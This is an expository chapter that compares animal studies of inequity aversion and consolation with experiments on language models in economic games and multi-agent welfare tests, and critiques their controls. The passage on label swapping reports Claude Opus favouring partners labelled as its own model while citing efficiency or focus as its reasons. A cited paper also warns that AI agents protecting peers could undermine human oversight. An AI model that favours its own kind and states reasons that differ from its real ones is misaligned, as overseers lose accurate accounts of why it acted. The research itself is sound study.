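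To check whether the children were bargaining with the experimenter, McAuliffe and colleagues let a card determine some of the divisions. The children refused these as often as the divisions the experimenter chose. In a second experiment, some children played opposite an empty seat, the human counterpart of the empty cage. Many of them refused one sweet when four lay on the other side, though children refused more often when another child would have got the four. Children hardly ever refused four sweets for themselves unless another child was there to get only one.

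Disappointment can therefore look like disadvantageous inequity aversion in people as well as monkeys, but it does not explain well why someone would refuse the larger share. A researcher who can run only one test on a language model might do well to offer it a larger share than its partner gets, make the same offer with no partner, and see whether it objects in each case.

The empty-seat control is easy to reproduce. Suppose a payment system offers the subject model 2 credits and its partner 8, and a refusal cancels both payments. In the empty-seat version, the 8 credits go to an account that no agent uses. If the model refuses equally often in both versions, it is reacting to the larger number. A version in which a die sets the amounts would show whether the model is objecting to someone's choice of amounts.

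### What each game can measure

The Fehr–Schmidt formula shows which choices reveal α and which reveal β. Take a responder in the ultimatum game who receives an offer of *s* from 10 units, where *s* is less than 5. The proposer would keep 10 − *s*, so the responder would be 10 − 2*s* behind. Accepting is worth

s − α(10 − 2s)

and refusing is worth 0. The responder accepts if *s* + 2α*s* is at least 10α, which means that the lowest acceptable offer is

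s = 10α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with α = 0 accepts any offer. With α = 0.5 the threshold is 2.5 units, with α = 1 it is about 3.3, and with α = 4 it is about 4.4. The threshold approaches 5 as α grows but never reaches it, so a responder accepts an even split no matter how envious it is.

A dictator who gives away *s*, up to half, is ahead by 10 − 2*s* and has a satisfaction of

(10 − s) − β(10 − 2s) = 10(1 − β) + s(2β − 1)

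If β is above 0.5, the last term grows with *s*, so the dictator does best by giving 5. If β is below 0.5, the dictator does best by giving nothing, and at exactly 0.5, every gift from 0 to 5 is equally good. Giving more than half is never best, because it costs the dictator money and leaves them with less than the recipient.

A dictator's choice doesn't depend on α. Two players with β = 0.6 would both give exactly 5 units out of 10 as dictators, even if their values of α were very different. As a responder, a player with α = 0 would accept a single unit, while one with α = 4 would refuse anything below 4.4. An even split therefore doesn't show how a player would respond to getting less, although readers of a study may take it as a sign of a general sense of fairness. To learn how much a player resents getting less, the researcher has to make the player a poor offer.

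A proposer's offer in the ultimatum game is harder to interpret than either of these choices, because a generous offer can reflect the proposer's own β or a guess about the partner's α. A proposer who doesn't mind being ahead may still offer 4 units to a partner who would refuse 3.

### Language models as dictators

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to ten language models. Anyone can download the models' weights, and most of the models are small enough to run on a single graphics card.

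In this version of the dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. Player B can refuse, but then gets nothing while Player A keeps everything. This makes it an impunity game, with the subject model as Player A. A refusal can't hurt Player A, so the model has no reason to be generous just to avoid one.

Cook and colleagues described the game to the model in three ways. The model advised Player A, played for itself in a game addressed to "you" and "me", or read about Players A and B and took the role of Player A. The table shows the approximate share offered under each description, calculated from their regressions. The last two columns give their estimates of β and α, converted from logarithms. The table uses these letters as Fehr and Schmidt do, while Cook and colleagues swap them.

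| Model | Advising A | Playing for itself | In the role of A | β (dislike of getting more) | α (dislike of getting less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
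| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% | 3.7 | 1.1 |

Most models offered close to half when they played Player A. But Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering 1 percent when it advised Player A and offered 44 percent when it played Player A, although the money at stake was the same. An assistant advising a user presumably tries to get the user a good deal, so the low figure may reflect loyalty to the user more than indifference to fairness.

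The size of the pot made almost no difference. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign of consistent preferences, but a model that halved every pot out of habit would look equally consistent.

They also ran a "pie game", in which Player B chooses which share to take. A selfish Player A should split evenly, because Player B would take any larger share. All eight models reported for this game offered about half. This is a sensible check on whether the models can follow a game, but a model that always splits evenly would pass it without understanding the game.

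Some models' written reasons suggest that they misunderstood the main game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by saying that offers of "around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3, which offered nothing, wrote that it was "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Both reasons fit the ultimatum game, where the proposer loses money if the offer is refused. Written reasons are unreliable, but these suggest that some of the even splits may have been cautious offers from models that mistook the game for the ultimatum game. Asking each model what Player A would receive after a refusal would have shown how common the mistake was.

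### What the estimates mean

The formula predicts that a dictator will give either nothing or half, so it can't explain an offer of 30 percent. Cook and colleagues therefore add random variation. The more satisfying an offer is, the more likely the model is to choose it, and a further parameter controls how often it chooses a less satisfying one. With the estimates for Phi 4, an even split is about 23 times as likely as offering nothing, but less than twice as likely as offering 40 percent.

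For comparison, Cook and colleagues cite a study that pools experiments on people and estimates both dislikes at between about 0.4 and 0.5. They swap the usual letters for the two dislikes, so they may have matched these figures to the wrong ones. That would make little difference, because every estimate in the table except Maverick's β is at least twice as large. They conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

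The β estimates support strong reluctance to keep more than half, at least in this game. Taken literally, estimates above 1 also imply that a player who is ahead would rather destroy one of its own dollars than keep it, even if the partner gains nothing. A dictator game can't test that prediction, because each dollar the dictator gives up goes to the partner. To test it, the researcher would have to let the model destroy some of its own money without giving it to the partner.

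The α estimates are much weaker evidence, because nobody offered these models a poor share. Cook and colleagues infer their dislike of getting less from how rarely the models gave away more than half, and a model could avoid that for many reasons, including a preference for keeping money. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, made some of the lowest offers and has the highest α in the table, yet we have no idea what it would do if another player kept 80 percent.

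### Changing the models' choices

Cook and colleagues then tried to shift the offers in three ways. One, which they call prompt masking, was to rewrite the game as a different kind of transaction with the same payoffs. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount. If the buyer accepts, the trader gets the discounted price, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market rate. Offering no discount earns the most, as offering nothing does in the original game. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in this version. More generally, offers moved towards zero as the other party became more anonymous and the situation looked less like sharing out a pot.

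They describe the models' fairness as fragile on this evidence, and the written reasoning suggests that the disguise made models rely less on what they had read about dictator games. But the disguise changes the relationship between the parties as well as the wording. Few people would call a trader unfair for selling currency at the market price to an institution that could buy it elsewhere. A model with a stable sense of fairness could split a pot evenly and still offer no discount. A drop in offers would be better evidence of fragility if the new story still involved two parties with an equal claim to the money.

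Personas had much less effect. Cook and colleagues asked the models to answer as each of 60 fictional Americans from a public collection, in around 25,000 runs per model. The persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6 percent in any other model's. Gemma 3 began to offer something when it had a persona, and offered less as someone with a background in business, education or STEM. The other models mostly made the same offers but gave different reasons for them. Mistral Small 3.1, answering as an accountant, offered 45 percent and called it a practical compromise that suited her professional values. These personas described jobs, families and home towns. Describing someone directly as selfish can have a far larger effect. Bin Tareaf found that a self-interested persona ended cooperation altogether in two models.

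The last method changes the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed by a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". For each prompt, they recorded the numbers the model computes at each stage of processing, then subtracted one set from the other. The result is a control vector, a direction in the model's activity that roughly corresponds to the difference between self-interest and fairness. They could add this vector to the model's activity, at any strength, while the model played a game.

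They built the vectors from the currency-trading story and tested them on the ordinary dictator game, taking about 100 answers at each strength. Pushing towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and pushing towards fairness moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when they pushed hard enough. Since the vectors came from a different story, they must have captured more than the details of currency trading. But they came from prompts that told the model to be fair or to optimise rationally. The experiment shows that those instructions leave a trace inside the model that can change its offers, but not whether the model relies on the same trace when nobody has mentioned fairness.

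### Language models in the ultimatum game

Unlike a dictator game, the ultimatum game lets the second player reject the offer. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play both proposer and responder. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the other player was a person or an AI, and whether the model played for itself or advised someone. They ran every combination at least 50 times, each time from a fresh prompt. As responders, the models had to name the lowest share to accept.

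They describe three patterns of play:

- In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a proposer keeps almost everything and a responder accepts almost anything.
- In "human mode", a proposer offers something close to half and a responder rejects low offers.
- In "altruistic mode", a proposer gives away considerably more than half.

The table gives each model's averages. The last column gives the α that would produce the model's average threshold, according to the formula for the lowest acceptable offer.

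| Model | Share offered as proposer | Lowest share accepted | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% | 1.3 |

Human proposers offer slightly more than 40 percent of the money on average. Llama 3.3 makes fairly human-like offers, but as a responder it would accept a tenth of the money. It was more extreme when playing for itself against another AI for 10 dollars, where it offered about 92 percent and would have accepted about 2 percent. Measuring only its offers would not show how little it would accept.

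Mistral 7B comes closest to showing resentment at getting less, but its implied α of 7.1 is not very precise. Near an even split, small changes in the threshold produce large changes in α, so a threshold of 45 percent would have given an α of 4.5. The model's answers also varied a good deal. A model that answered "50–50" to any question about dividing money would produce much the same average.

These averages don't show the large effect of the model's role. Llama 3.3's offers were about 72 percentage points lower when it advised a person than when it played for itself. Cook and colleagues also found that a model can be far less generous when acting for a user than when acting for itself. Anyone making a claim about a model's fairness should state which role the researchers tested.

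Altruistic mode is not inequity aversion of either kind, because a proposer who gives away 9 of 10 dollars ends up 8 dollars behind, and a partner who dislikes inequality would have accepted 5. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that post-training has made some models too accommodating. The models' written reasons are mostly about the risk of refusal. Mistral 7B, for instance, recommended keeping 1 dollar and giving 9 to make acceptance more likely, which greatly overstates the risk. Alternatively, some models may have misread the answer form, which had one box labelled "keep" and another labelled "distribute". A model that interprets the task as distributing 10 dollars may put all 10 in the "distribute" box.

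Fear of refusal could also explain why Gemma 3 offered 23 percent here but nothing in Cook and colleagues' experiment, where Player B couldn't punish a low offer. But Gemma 3 offered people about 24 percentage points less than it offered other AIs. A proposer worried about refusal would be unlikely to offer people less, since they are known for turning down low offers.

The responder results have limits too. The models named a threshold without ever facing an actual offer, so the results show what share a model says it would accept. In half of the conditions, the models were asked what the user "should" accept, which is a request for advice. Every condition also included another player. Without a version that has no other player, a threshold of 36 percent could reflect resentment at the proposer's larger share or a feeling that a small part of 10 dollars is too little. McAuliffe and colleagues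 describe an experiment by Sanfey and others in which people refused many unequal offers from a computer, though they refused more from a person.

### Paying to punish unfairness to others

A sense of fairness usually includes some willingness to enforce it, and people will enforce it even when they are not the victim. In a third-party punishment game, an observer watches a dictator divide money with another player and can then pay to reduce the dictator's earnings.

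In such a test, envy can look like concern for the victim. Suppose a dictator keeps 90 points and gives 10, while the observer has 50 and can pay 5 to take 15 from the dictator. Paying narrows the observer's gap behind the dictator from 40 points to 30, so an observer who hates being behind may punish for that reason alone. If the observer starts with 100 points instead, punishment increases the lead over the dictator from 10 to 20 and only reduces the lead over the victim from 90 to 85. The two dislikes in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, of being behind and of being ahead, then give little reason to pay, and an observer who pays anyway is more plausibly objecting to how the dictator treated the victim.

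Li and Shirado's results suggest that the distinction matters for language models, since GPT-4o punished players who had cheated someone else far more often than players who had cheated GPT-4o itself. That looks more like enforcing a norm than resenting a loss. But these players had cheated by failing to cooperate, not by dividing anything unequally. To test for inequity aversion, a researcher could show the observer the same 90–10 division twice, once as the dictator's decision and once as the result of a die roll. An observer that pays to reduce the larger share in both cases is objecting to the unequal outcome, while one that does so only when the dictator chose the division is objecting to that decision.

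## Testing for consolation

A chimpanzee that grooms the loser of a fight may not be consoling it, because chimpanzees often groom each other anyway. A researcher has to show that the loser gets more friendly contact than usual. In a biographical memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences (2025), Sarah Brosnan recounts how de Waal did this at a Dutch zoo by comparing the period after a fight with the same period on a day without one. He was studying how former opponents make up, but researchers can use the same comparison to test whether bystanders console the loser.

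### Comparing fights with calm days

Clay and de Waal (2013), in *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, applied this method to 36 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. After each fight, they observed the victim for ten minutes. They observed the same victim for another ten minutes at about the same time of day, normally the next day, provided it hadn't just been in another fight. They then sorted each pair of observations by when a bystander first made friendly contact with the victim, for example by embracing it:

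- In an attracted pair, the contact came sooner after the fight than in the calm period, or came only after the fight.
- In a dispersed pair, it came sooner in the calm period, or only then.
- In a neutral pair, it came at the same point in both periods or in neither.

The contact tendency is

100 × (attracted pairs − dispersed pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a bonobo victim has 20 pairs, of which 11 are attracted, 4 dispersed and 5 neutral. Its contact tendency is 100 × (11 − 4) / 20 = 35 percent. If bystanders embraced it just as often and as soon on calm days, attracted and dispersed pairs would roughly cancel out, and the tendency would be close to zero however affectionate the group was.

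Clay and de Waal counted only contact that the bystander started, because contact started by the victim is not evidence of the bystander's concern. Across 346 pairs, the average tendency to console was about 35 percent, and contact was most common in the first minute after a fight.

Bystanders might approach a victim for reasons other than consolation, such as to avoid becoming its next target or to make peace on the aggressor's behalf. But the bonobos mostly consoled relatives and close companions, and the bystanders that victims usually attacked were not the most frequent consolers. Consolation was also more common when the opponents had already made up, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were a substitute for reconciliation. Clay and de Waal still could not rule out simpler mechanisms, such as a learned habit of approaching screaming companions.

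The study also tested whether consolation reduced the victim's stress, using self-scratching as a sign of stress. Victims scratched 0.37 times a minute in calm periods, 0.43 times after fights with no friendly contact, and 0.19 times after fights followed by consolation. Friendly contact in calm periods had no such effect, so the drop doesn't seem to be a general effect of touch.

This is mixed evidence that consolation relieves victims. The rise from 0.37 to 0.43 was not significant, so this measure does not clearly show that the fights had stressed the victims. The difference between consoled and unconsoled victims was also not significant after Clay and de Waal corrected for multiple tests. And since the bystanders chose whom to console, they may have preferred victims that were already calming down.

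### The prairie vole experiment

In an experiment, researchers can decide which animal gets stressed. In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016) did this with prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. They stressed one vole out of another's sight, then observed how the second vole treated it. Voles groomed a stressed vole much more than usual if they already knew it, but not if it was a stranger.

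The stressful event was hidden from the companion, so the companion could respond only to the stressed vole. The comparison with strangers is evidence against an automatic response to any stressed animal. The companion's presence also buffered the stressed vole against the effects of stress. Burkett's (2016) dissertation, *The Neurobiology of Consolation in the Prairie Vole*, defines consolation as the combination of friendly behaviour directed at the distressed animal and this buffering. By that definition, a test for consolation has to measure the effect on the distressed animal as well as the comforter's behaviour.

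The companions' fear, anxiety and stress hormones rose to match those of the stressed vole. Burkett and colleagues take this as a sign of empathy, although a companion that has caught the other vole's stress might also groom to calm itself.

They then blocked the receptors for oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. When they did this in one brain region, the voles no longer gave their stressed companion extra grooming. According to the science news site Technology Networks, the treated voles still groomed themselves as before, so the drug had not just made them sluggish or unwilling to groom.

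Familiarity doesn't always matter. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* describes another rodent experiment, in which animals groomed stressed partners more than calm ones even when they had not shared a cage. They sniffed both equally, so the extra grooming did not simply reflect greater interest in the stressed animals.

In *Helping behavior in prairie voles*, Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues (2022) tested practical help instead. Voles learned to open a door so that a companion soaked in water could reach a safe area, and they got faster with practice. When the companion was dry, the voles did not get faster. This control changes only whether the companion is in distress, and a test of a language model should also change only that.

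### Why researchers use other agents

Checking whether a model replies kindly to a user who says her father has died is a weak test of a social disposition. The reply would almost certainly be kind, but post-training probably rewarded sympathy towards users. A model that had learned only to open with sympathy when a user is upset would pass as easily as one that responds to distress in general.

Researchers therefore use another agent as the partner. The agent isn't the model's user, and comforting it rarely helps with the assigned task. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) ran the most extensive set of such tests so far. They tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings:

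- In the manager setting, the subject model supervises a coding agent while an automated reviewer insults that agent.
- In the peer setting, the subject model works on its own task while an unrelated agent on a shared forum struggles with a proof.
- In the monitor setting, the subject model reviews a conversation in which one agent abuses another.
- In three coworker settings, the subject model can give up computing jobs, testing capacity or part of a budget so that another agent can do its work.
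- In the researcher setting, the subject model writes code for an experiment that might distress another model.

Cassel and colleagues define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for its own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm others who may have a welfare. They call what they measured "apparent" welfare regard because the same behaviour could have other causes. Claude Opus 4.8 showed it in 38 percent of cases on average, and the other models in 27 to 32 percent. All three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or belong to its fellowship programme. These averages combine nine quite different measures, so the results for individual settings are more informative about consolation.

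Using an agent as the partner doesn't remove the influence of training. Cassel and colleagues quote Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. According to the quoted passage, Claude should keep the same core values with other AI systems as with humans. Claude therefore has a written norm that covers kindness to agents, even if no prompt mentions it.

### The manager test

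In the manager setting, the subject model had to get a software bug fixed and the fix approved that night. A second model, the worker, wrote the code. A scripted reviewer made a reasonable request in each of five rounds and added contemptuous remarks in three of them, at one point calling the worker "a warm body". Cassel and colleagues had told the worker that its treatment affected it and that it should say so to its manager. This gave every manager a clear sign of distress, but the distress was partly scripted.

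Each of the five models played the manager in 20 runs with each of the five as workers, for 500 runs in total. Three copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the manager's messages without seeing which model had written them, and a message counted as comforting only if all three agreed. By this standard, managers comforted workers in 33 percent of runs. Counting messages that at least one judge considered comforting would have raised the figure to 43 percent.

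One Gemini manager told its worker that the reviewer's output "says nothing about your value". But managers filed a public report about the reviewer's conduct in only 4.4 percent of runs, and every manager that did so still got the fix approved.

The manager is responsible for the worker, so it is not quite a bystander. It also needs the worker to finish the job. In 91 percent of the runs in which the manager comforted the worker, it also told the worker to ignore the remarks, which could be concern for the worker or a way to keep it working. If the last insult came after the reviewer had approved the fix, comforting the worker would no longer help the manager finish the job.

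The prompt also included an instruction for the manager to "use your judgment to step in and handle the situation", which suggests that there is a situation to handle. A neutral version would leave this instruction out.

### The peer test

The peer setting is closer to consolation as primatologists define it, because the subject model has no part in the other agent's trouble. Both agents had access to a forum where coding agents post about their work. The subject model had its own programming task and a fixed deadline. The partner was trying to write a very difficult proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its instructions said that two earlier proofs had failed that day and asked it to be candid about how the work was going. Nobody told the subject model that the partner existed, so it could learn of the trouble only by reading the forum.

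The test again used 500 runs, 20 for each pairing. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 judged transcripts with the models' names removed, and both had to agree. Subject models supported the partner, by comforting it or specifically praising its work or qualities, in 14 percent of runs. They offered practical help in 9 percent.

Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 together comforted a worker in 43 percent of runs but supported a peer in only 14 percent. Cassel and colleagues suggest that managers may feel more responsible for their workers. Another reason for the gap is that a manager has to talk to its worker, while a peer can ignore the forum. GPT-5.5 addressed the peer in only 23 percent of runs and supported it in 5 percent. It therefore offered support in roughly a fifth of the runs in which it addressed the peer, which is no lower than its 16 percent as a manager. Opus offered support in just under half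 of the runs in which it addressed the peer, compared with 69 percent as a manager.

Grok never supported the peer, but this doesn't show that it ignores distress, because it got stuck posting messages such as "idle". Of its 37,119 messages, 88 percent were exact repeats. Cassel and colleagues treat this as a failure to engage rather than a decision not to comfort. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, it is a performance failure that reveals little about competence.

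### Comfort and material help

The table shows the results for every setting except the researcher one. The figures are percentages of runs, except for "Jobs given up", which is the average share of its own computing jobs that the model gave up.

| Model | Comforted worker | Supported peer | Offered peer help | Jobs given up | Gave testing capacity | Gave money | Intervened as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
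| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69 | 15 | 3 | 19 | 36 | 26 | 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 5 | 3 | 23 | 95 | 3 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 | 22 | 29 | 16 | 86 | 8 | 62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 88 | 19 | 97 |
| Kimi K3 | 34 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 98 | 4 | 56 |
| Valid runs in total | 500 | 500 | 500 | 454 | 500 | 489 | 1,499 |

The models that offered more kind words did not give more material help. Opus comforted workers most often but gave away testing capacity least often, while Grok almost never comforted anyone and gave up the largest share of its jobs. A ranking based only on comfort would put Opus far above Grok, but the order reverses if the measure is jobs given up.

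Material generosity also varied greatly between similar settings. GPT-5.5 gave away testing capacity in 95 percent of runs but money in only 3 percent, although giving money would not have set back its own work any more. The instructions may explain much of this difference. The model was instructed to do what the situation called for in the capacity setting, but to complete its assigned purchases in the money setting. One GPT-5.5 agent refused to share money, repeatedly giving its own unfinished list as the reason.

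Cassel and colleagues showed the effect of instructions more directly by giving Opus different roles in the capacity setting. It almost always gave when they made it responsible for dividing capacity among all the agents, but almost never when they told it to concentrate on its own service.

### Changing how distressed the partner is

In one version of the peer test, Cassel and colleagues replaced the live partner with a single scripted message and varied how distressed it sounded across five levels. Opus, the only model they tested this way, had 12 minutes left and needed nearly all of them for its own task. It could either reply or keep working, and it made 150 decisions at each level. A separate model also rated the distress in each message from 0 to 3.

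| Level | What the partner wrote, in brief | Distress rating | Opus replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Making steady progress | 1 | 1.3% |
| Mild | Slower than hoped, but has found a path | 1 | 0% |
| Moderate | It isn't clicking, so regrouping | 2 | 0.7% |
| High | Stuck for hours, frustrated and doubtful | 2 | 94.7% |
| Extreme | Completely stuck, exhausted and demoralised | 3 | 100% |

This is the study's best evidence that Opus responds to something about the partner's state rather than being friendly to everyone. The message with no distress is the control, like the dry vole, and Opus almost always ignored it.

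But the messages differ in more than distress. The moderate and high messages got the same rating, but the reply rate rose from under 1 percent to almost 95 percent. The partner in the moderate message was regrouping, which suggests that it had a plan, while the partner in the high message was stuck and doubted that it could finish. Opus may have been responding to the partner's need for help with the proof rather than to its frustration. The measure can't separate these two explanations because it counts any reply, including a purely technical one.

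Two more messages could test whether a model responds to distress or to need. In one, the partner would calmly report that it had been stuck for hours and had no ideas left. In the other, it would say that it had finished the proof but felt exhausted and worthless. A model that responds to distress should reply to the second message and offer comfort rather than advice about Lean.

### Changing the cost of intervening

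Consolation that requires no sacrifice could be mere politeness, so it helps to test whether a model will still offer it when it has to give something up. In a version of the monitor setting, Cassel and colleagues told Opus how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened in an abusive one. Opus intervened every time when the number was 0 or 1. The rate fell to 92 percent at 3 conversations, 68 percent at 10, 48 percent at 30 and 18 percent at 200. Each figure comes from 60 decisions, except the one for 30 conversations, which comes from 120.

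These figures cover only three of the six conversations tested. In the other three, Opus intervened at least 80 percent of the time at every cost. The smooth decline therefore describes only the abusive conversations in which cost mattered.

Opus also gave up nothing of its own by intervening here. The other conversations in the queue lost out instead, and some of those might contain abuse too. A monitor could therefore reasonably intervene less as the queue grew, either out of concern for every agent in it or only to clear it. The prompt also included an instruction to keep each conversation "a healthy, productive interaction", which comes close to an explicit rule against letting the abuse continue. The peer test with scripted messages is a better test of sacrifice, because replying to the peer took time away from Opus's own task.

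### Swapping the partner's name

Bonobos and voles treat familiar companions better than others. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a familiar companion may be a partner from its own model family, but such a partner may also write and ask for things differently from other partners. Cassel and colleagues changed the partner's label in the money setting to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the behaviour.

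Opus had 12,382 dollars and needed 12,245 for its own six purchases. The partner had nothing and needed 1,987, so paying for the partner's list meant giving up at least one purchase. The partner was either Opus or GPT-5.5, and the label Opus saw was either true or false. The table shows how often Opus gave the money, out of 80 runs for each combination.

| Actual partner | Labelled Opus 4.8 | Labelled GPT-5.5 |
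|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus got the money 51 percent of the time, while Opus labelled as GPT-5.5 got it 15 percent. When Cassel and colleagues pooled the runs, the label made a large difference (55 against 21 percent) and the actual partner made almost none (37 against 39 percent). The partner always saw its own real name and didn't know how it was labelled, so the way it asked can't explain the label's effect.

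Opus rarely gave the partner's label as its reason. When it shared with partners labelled Claude, it usually said this was efficient, and when it refused others, it usually said it had to focus on its own task. In a separate set of 40 runs between two copies of Opus, Cassel and colleagues also obtained summaries of its reasoning. The summaries mentioned the partner's identity in 20 runs, and a judge concluded that in 10 runs Opus had described it as a reason for its choice.

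The label experiment concerns money, and the bias may not extend to comfort. As a manager, Opus comforted Opus workers in 70 percent of runs and other workers in 69 percent. As a peer, it supported each group in 15 percent. Gemini comforted Gemini workers more often than others, 85 percent compared with 35 percent. But other models also tended to comfort Gemini workers more than most other workers, so Gemini may express distress in a way that attracts comfort. Swapping the labels in the manager setting would help show whether the difference comes from the label or from how Gemini expresses distress.

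Small differences between labels also need replication. In the first run of the monitor setting, Opus intervened in 85 percent of conversations when the abused agent was labelled Opus, compared with 63 percent for the other labels. When Cassel and colleagues repeated the test with twice as many runs per label, the gap shrank to 3 percentage points.

### Protecting models in experiments

In the researcher setting, a user asks the subject model to build an experiment, such as one that gives another model impossible tasks and records how upset its messages become. The subject model has no distressed partner in this setting. Cassel and colleagues collected 25 responses for each version of the request. Opus raised concerns about the other model's welfare in 45 percent of cases and took some protective step in 56 percent, for example by adding a way for the other model to stop. Gemini almost never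 did either.

In one experiment, Opus raised concerns in 38 percent of cases when the user gave no reason for the work, 59 percent when the user cited safety, and 98 percent when the user cited AI welfare. None of the requests suggested that the experiment itself might cause harm, but the word "welfare" seems to have prompted the model to consider that possibility.

Opus was also more concerned about larger models. Across 66 open models, the rank correlation between model size and Opus's concern was 0.86. In one case, Opus reasoned that lying to a very small model "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". This suggests that Opus's response depends partly on whom the experiment might harm, though larger models also tend to be newer and more famous.

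Some subject models wrote a message to tell the other model, after the experiment, that its failure had been arranged. In 35 percent of the cases that the judges credited, the code never delivered the message, so it could not have comforted the other model.

### What the animal studies controlled for

Cassel and colleagues say they lack strong evidence that concern for the partner caused any of this behaviour. The models might be generally averse to text that sounds distressed, or might be following human norms of politeness. Sharing might come from trained helpfulness, an assumption that the agents have a common goal, or a sense that copies of a model are one individual. The models may also have recognised the scenarios as tests, although they said so in less than 1 percent of transcripts. Cassel and colleagues also assume that if models have any welfare, what is good for people, such as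 kind words, would be good for models too.

Better controls could address some of these explanations. Unlike the animal studies, the main manager and peer tests have no equivalent of the calm day. The reviewer insulted the worker in every run, and nearly every peer was struggling, so we don't know how often the same models would have written "you're doing great" to a worker nobody had insulted.

The researcher can run the manager test in pairs, using the same reviewer's requests with and without the insults. Suppose the model comforts the worker in 60 of 100 runs with insults and 28 of 100 without. If timing doesn't matter, the contact tendency is the difference between the two rates, 32 percentage points. The researcher can start both runs from exactly the same point, whereas the bonobo researchers had to wait for another day to make their comparison.

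None of the tests includes a control in which the text is equally emotional but no one is in distress. For example, the worker could find the same despairing words in a file of sample sentences for testing software and report them to its manager. If the manager offers comfort as often as before, it is probably responding to the words rather than to someone in distress. If it comforts the worker only when the words describe the worker's own state, it has passed a harder test than the existing ones. The empty cage in the grape experiments was meant to serve as a similar control.

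The study also doesn't show whether comfort changes the partner, the other half of Burkett's definition. Cassel and colleagues counted signs of distress in the workers' messages, but they don't report whether comforted workers showed fewer afterwards. Comparing comforted workers with the rest would not be enough, because managers may comfort the most distressed workers. In half the runs, a researcher could instead replace each comforting message with a neutral one containing the same instructions before the worker sees it. If workers write fewer distressed messages after the comforting messages than after the neutral ones, the comfort has had an effect.

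Even that would be evidence about the worker's behaviour rather than its feelings. A worker whose prompt tells it to report distress may stop doing so after being consoled because conversations usually become more cheerful after someone has been kind. Vole researchers had the same problem with grooming, so measures such as stress hormones were useful to them. A model's internal representations of emotion might be useful in a similar way, but their relation to feeling is much less clear.

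### Inter-AI morality

Cassel and colleagues present their work as a contribution to a broader research programme. In *Inter-AI morality*, Lucius Caviola, Caspar Kaiser, Carter Allen and Jeff Sebo (2026) propose a field that would study how AI systems view and treat one another, and how they should. They distinguish four scales: pairs, small groups, organisations and whole populations. They also ask how a system's concern for others changes with what it must give up to help and with who receives the help. Helping other AI systems isn't always desirable, since an agent that protects its peers may interfere with human oversight of them.

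The seven settings cover only pairs, and consolation could look different in a group. A bystander may leave the comforting to someone else, or copy whoever comforts first. Cassel and colleagues ran a single 36-hour session in which nine agents played separate copies of a Pokémon game and shared a chat channel. One agent, Claude Opus 5, sent more than half of the messages that addressed another agent by name. The researchers counted whom the agents addressed, not what they said, so the session doesn't show whether any agent consoled another that was losing.

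## Analysing the results: a worked example

The capuchin experiments did not settle whether a monkey objects to its neighbour getting a grape or only to getting cucumber itself. Researchers can design tests for language models that separate the two, but a careless analysis can lose the distinction even when the design is good. The study below and its results are invented.

The subject model and a scripted partner check invoices for an automated payment system. They do equal amounts of work, and after each batch the system offers the model 2 credits, which the model can later spend on a task of its own. The model may accept or refuse, while the partner always accepts. A refusal cancels every payment for that batch, so the model can eliminate an unequal division by refusing. The researcher has written 40 scenarios like this one, each with a different job, such as translating menus or labelling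 photographs, and has applied the earlier checklist of controls to all of them.

| Condition | Subject is offered | Partner is offered | Where the higher pay of 8 credits appears | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal low pay | 2 | 2 | Nowhere | 5% |
| Partner paid more | 2 | 8 | In the partner's account | 22% |
| Higher pay shown | 2 | 2 | In the pay log, as a rate that nobody receives | 19% |
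| Empty account | 2 | 2 | In an account that no agent uses | 18% |

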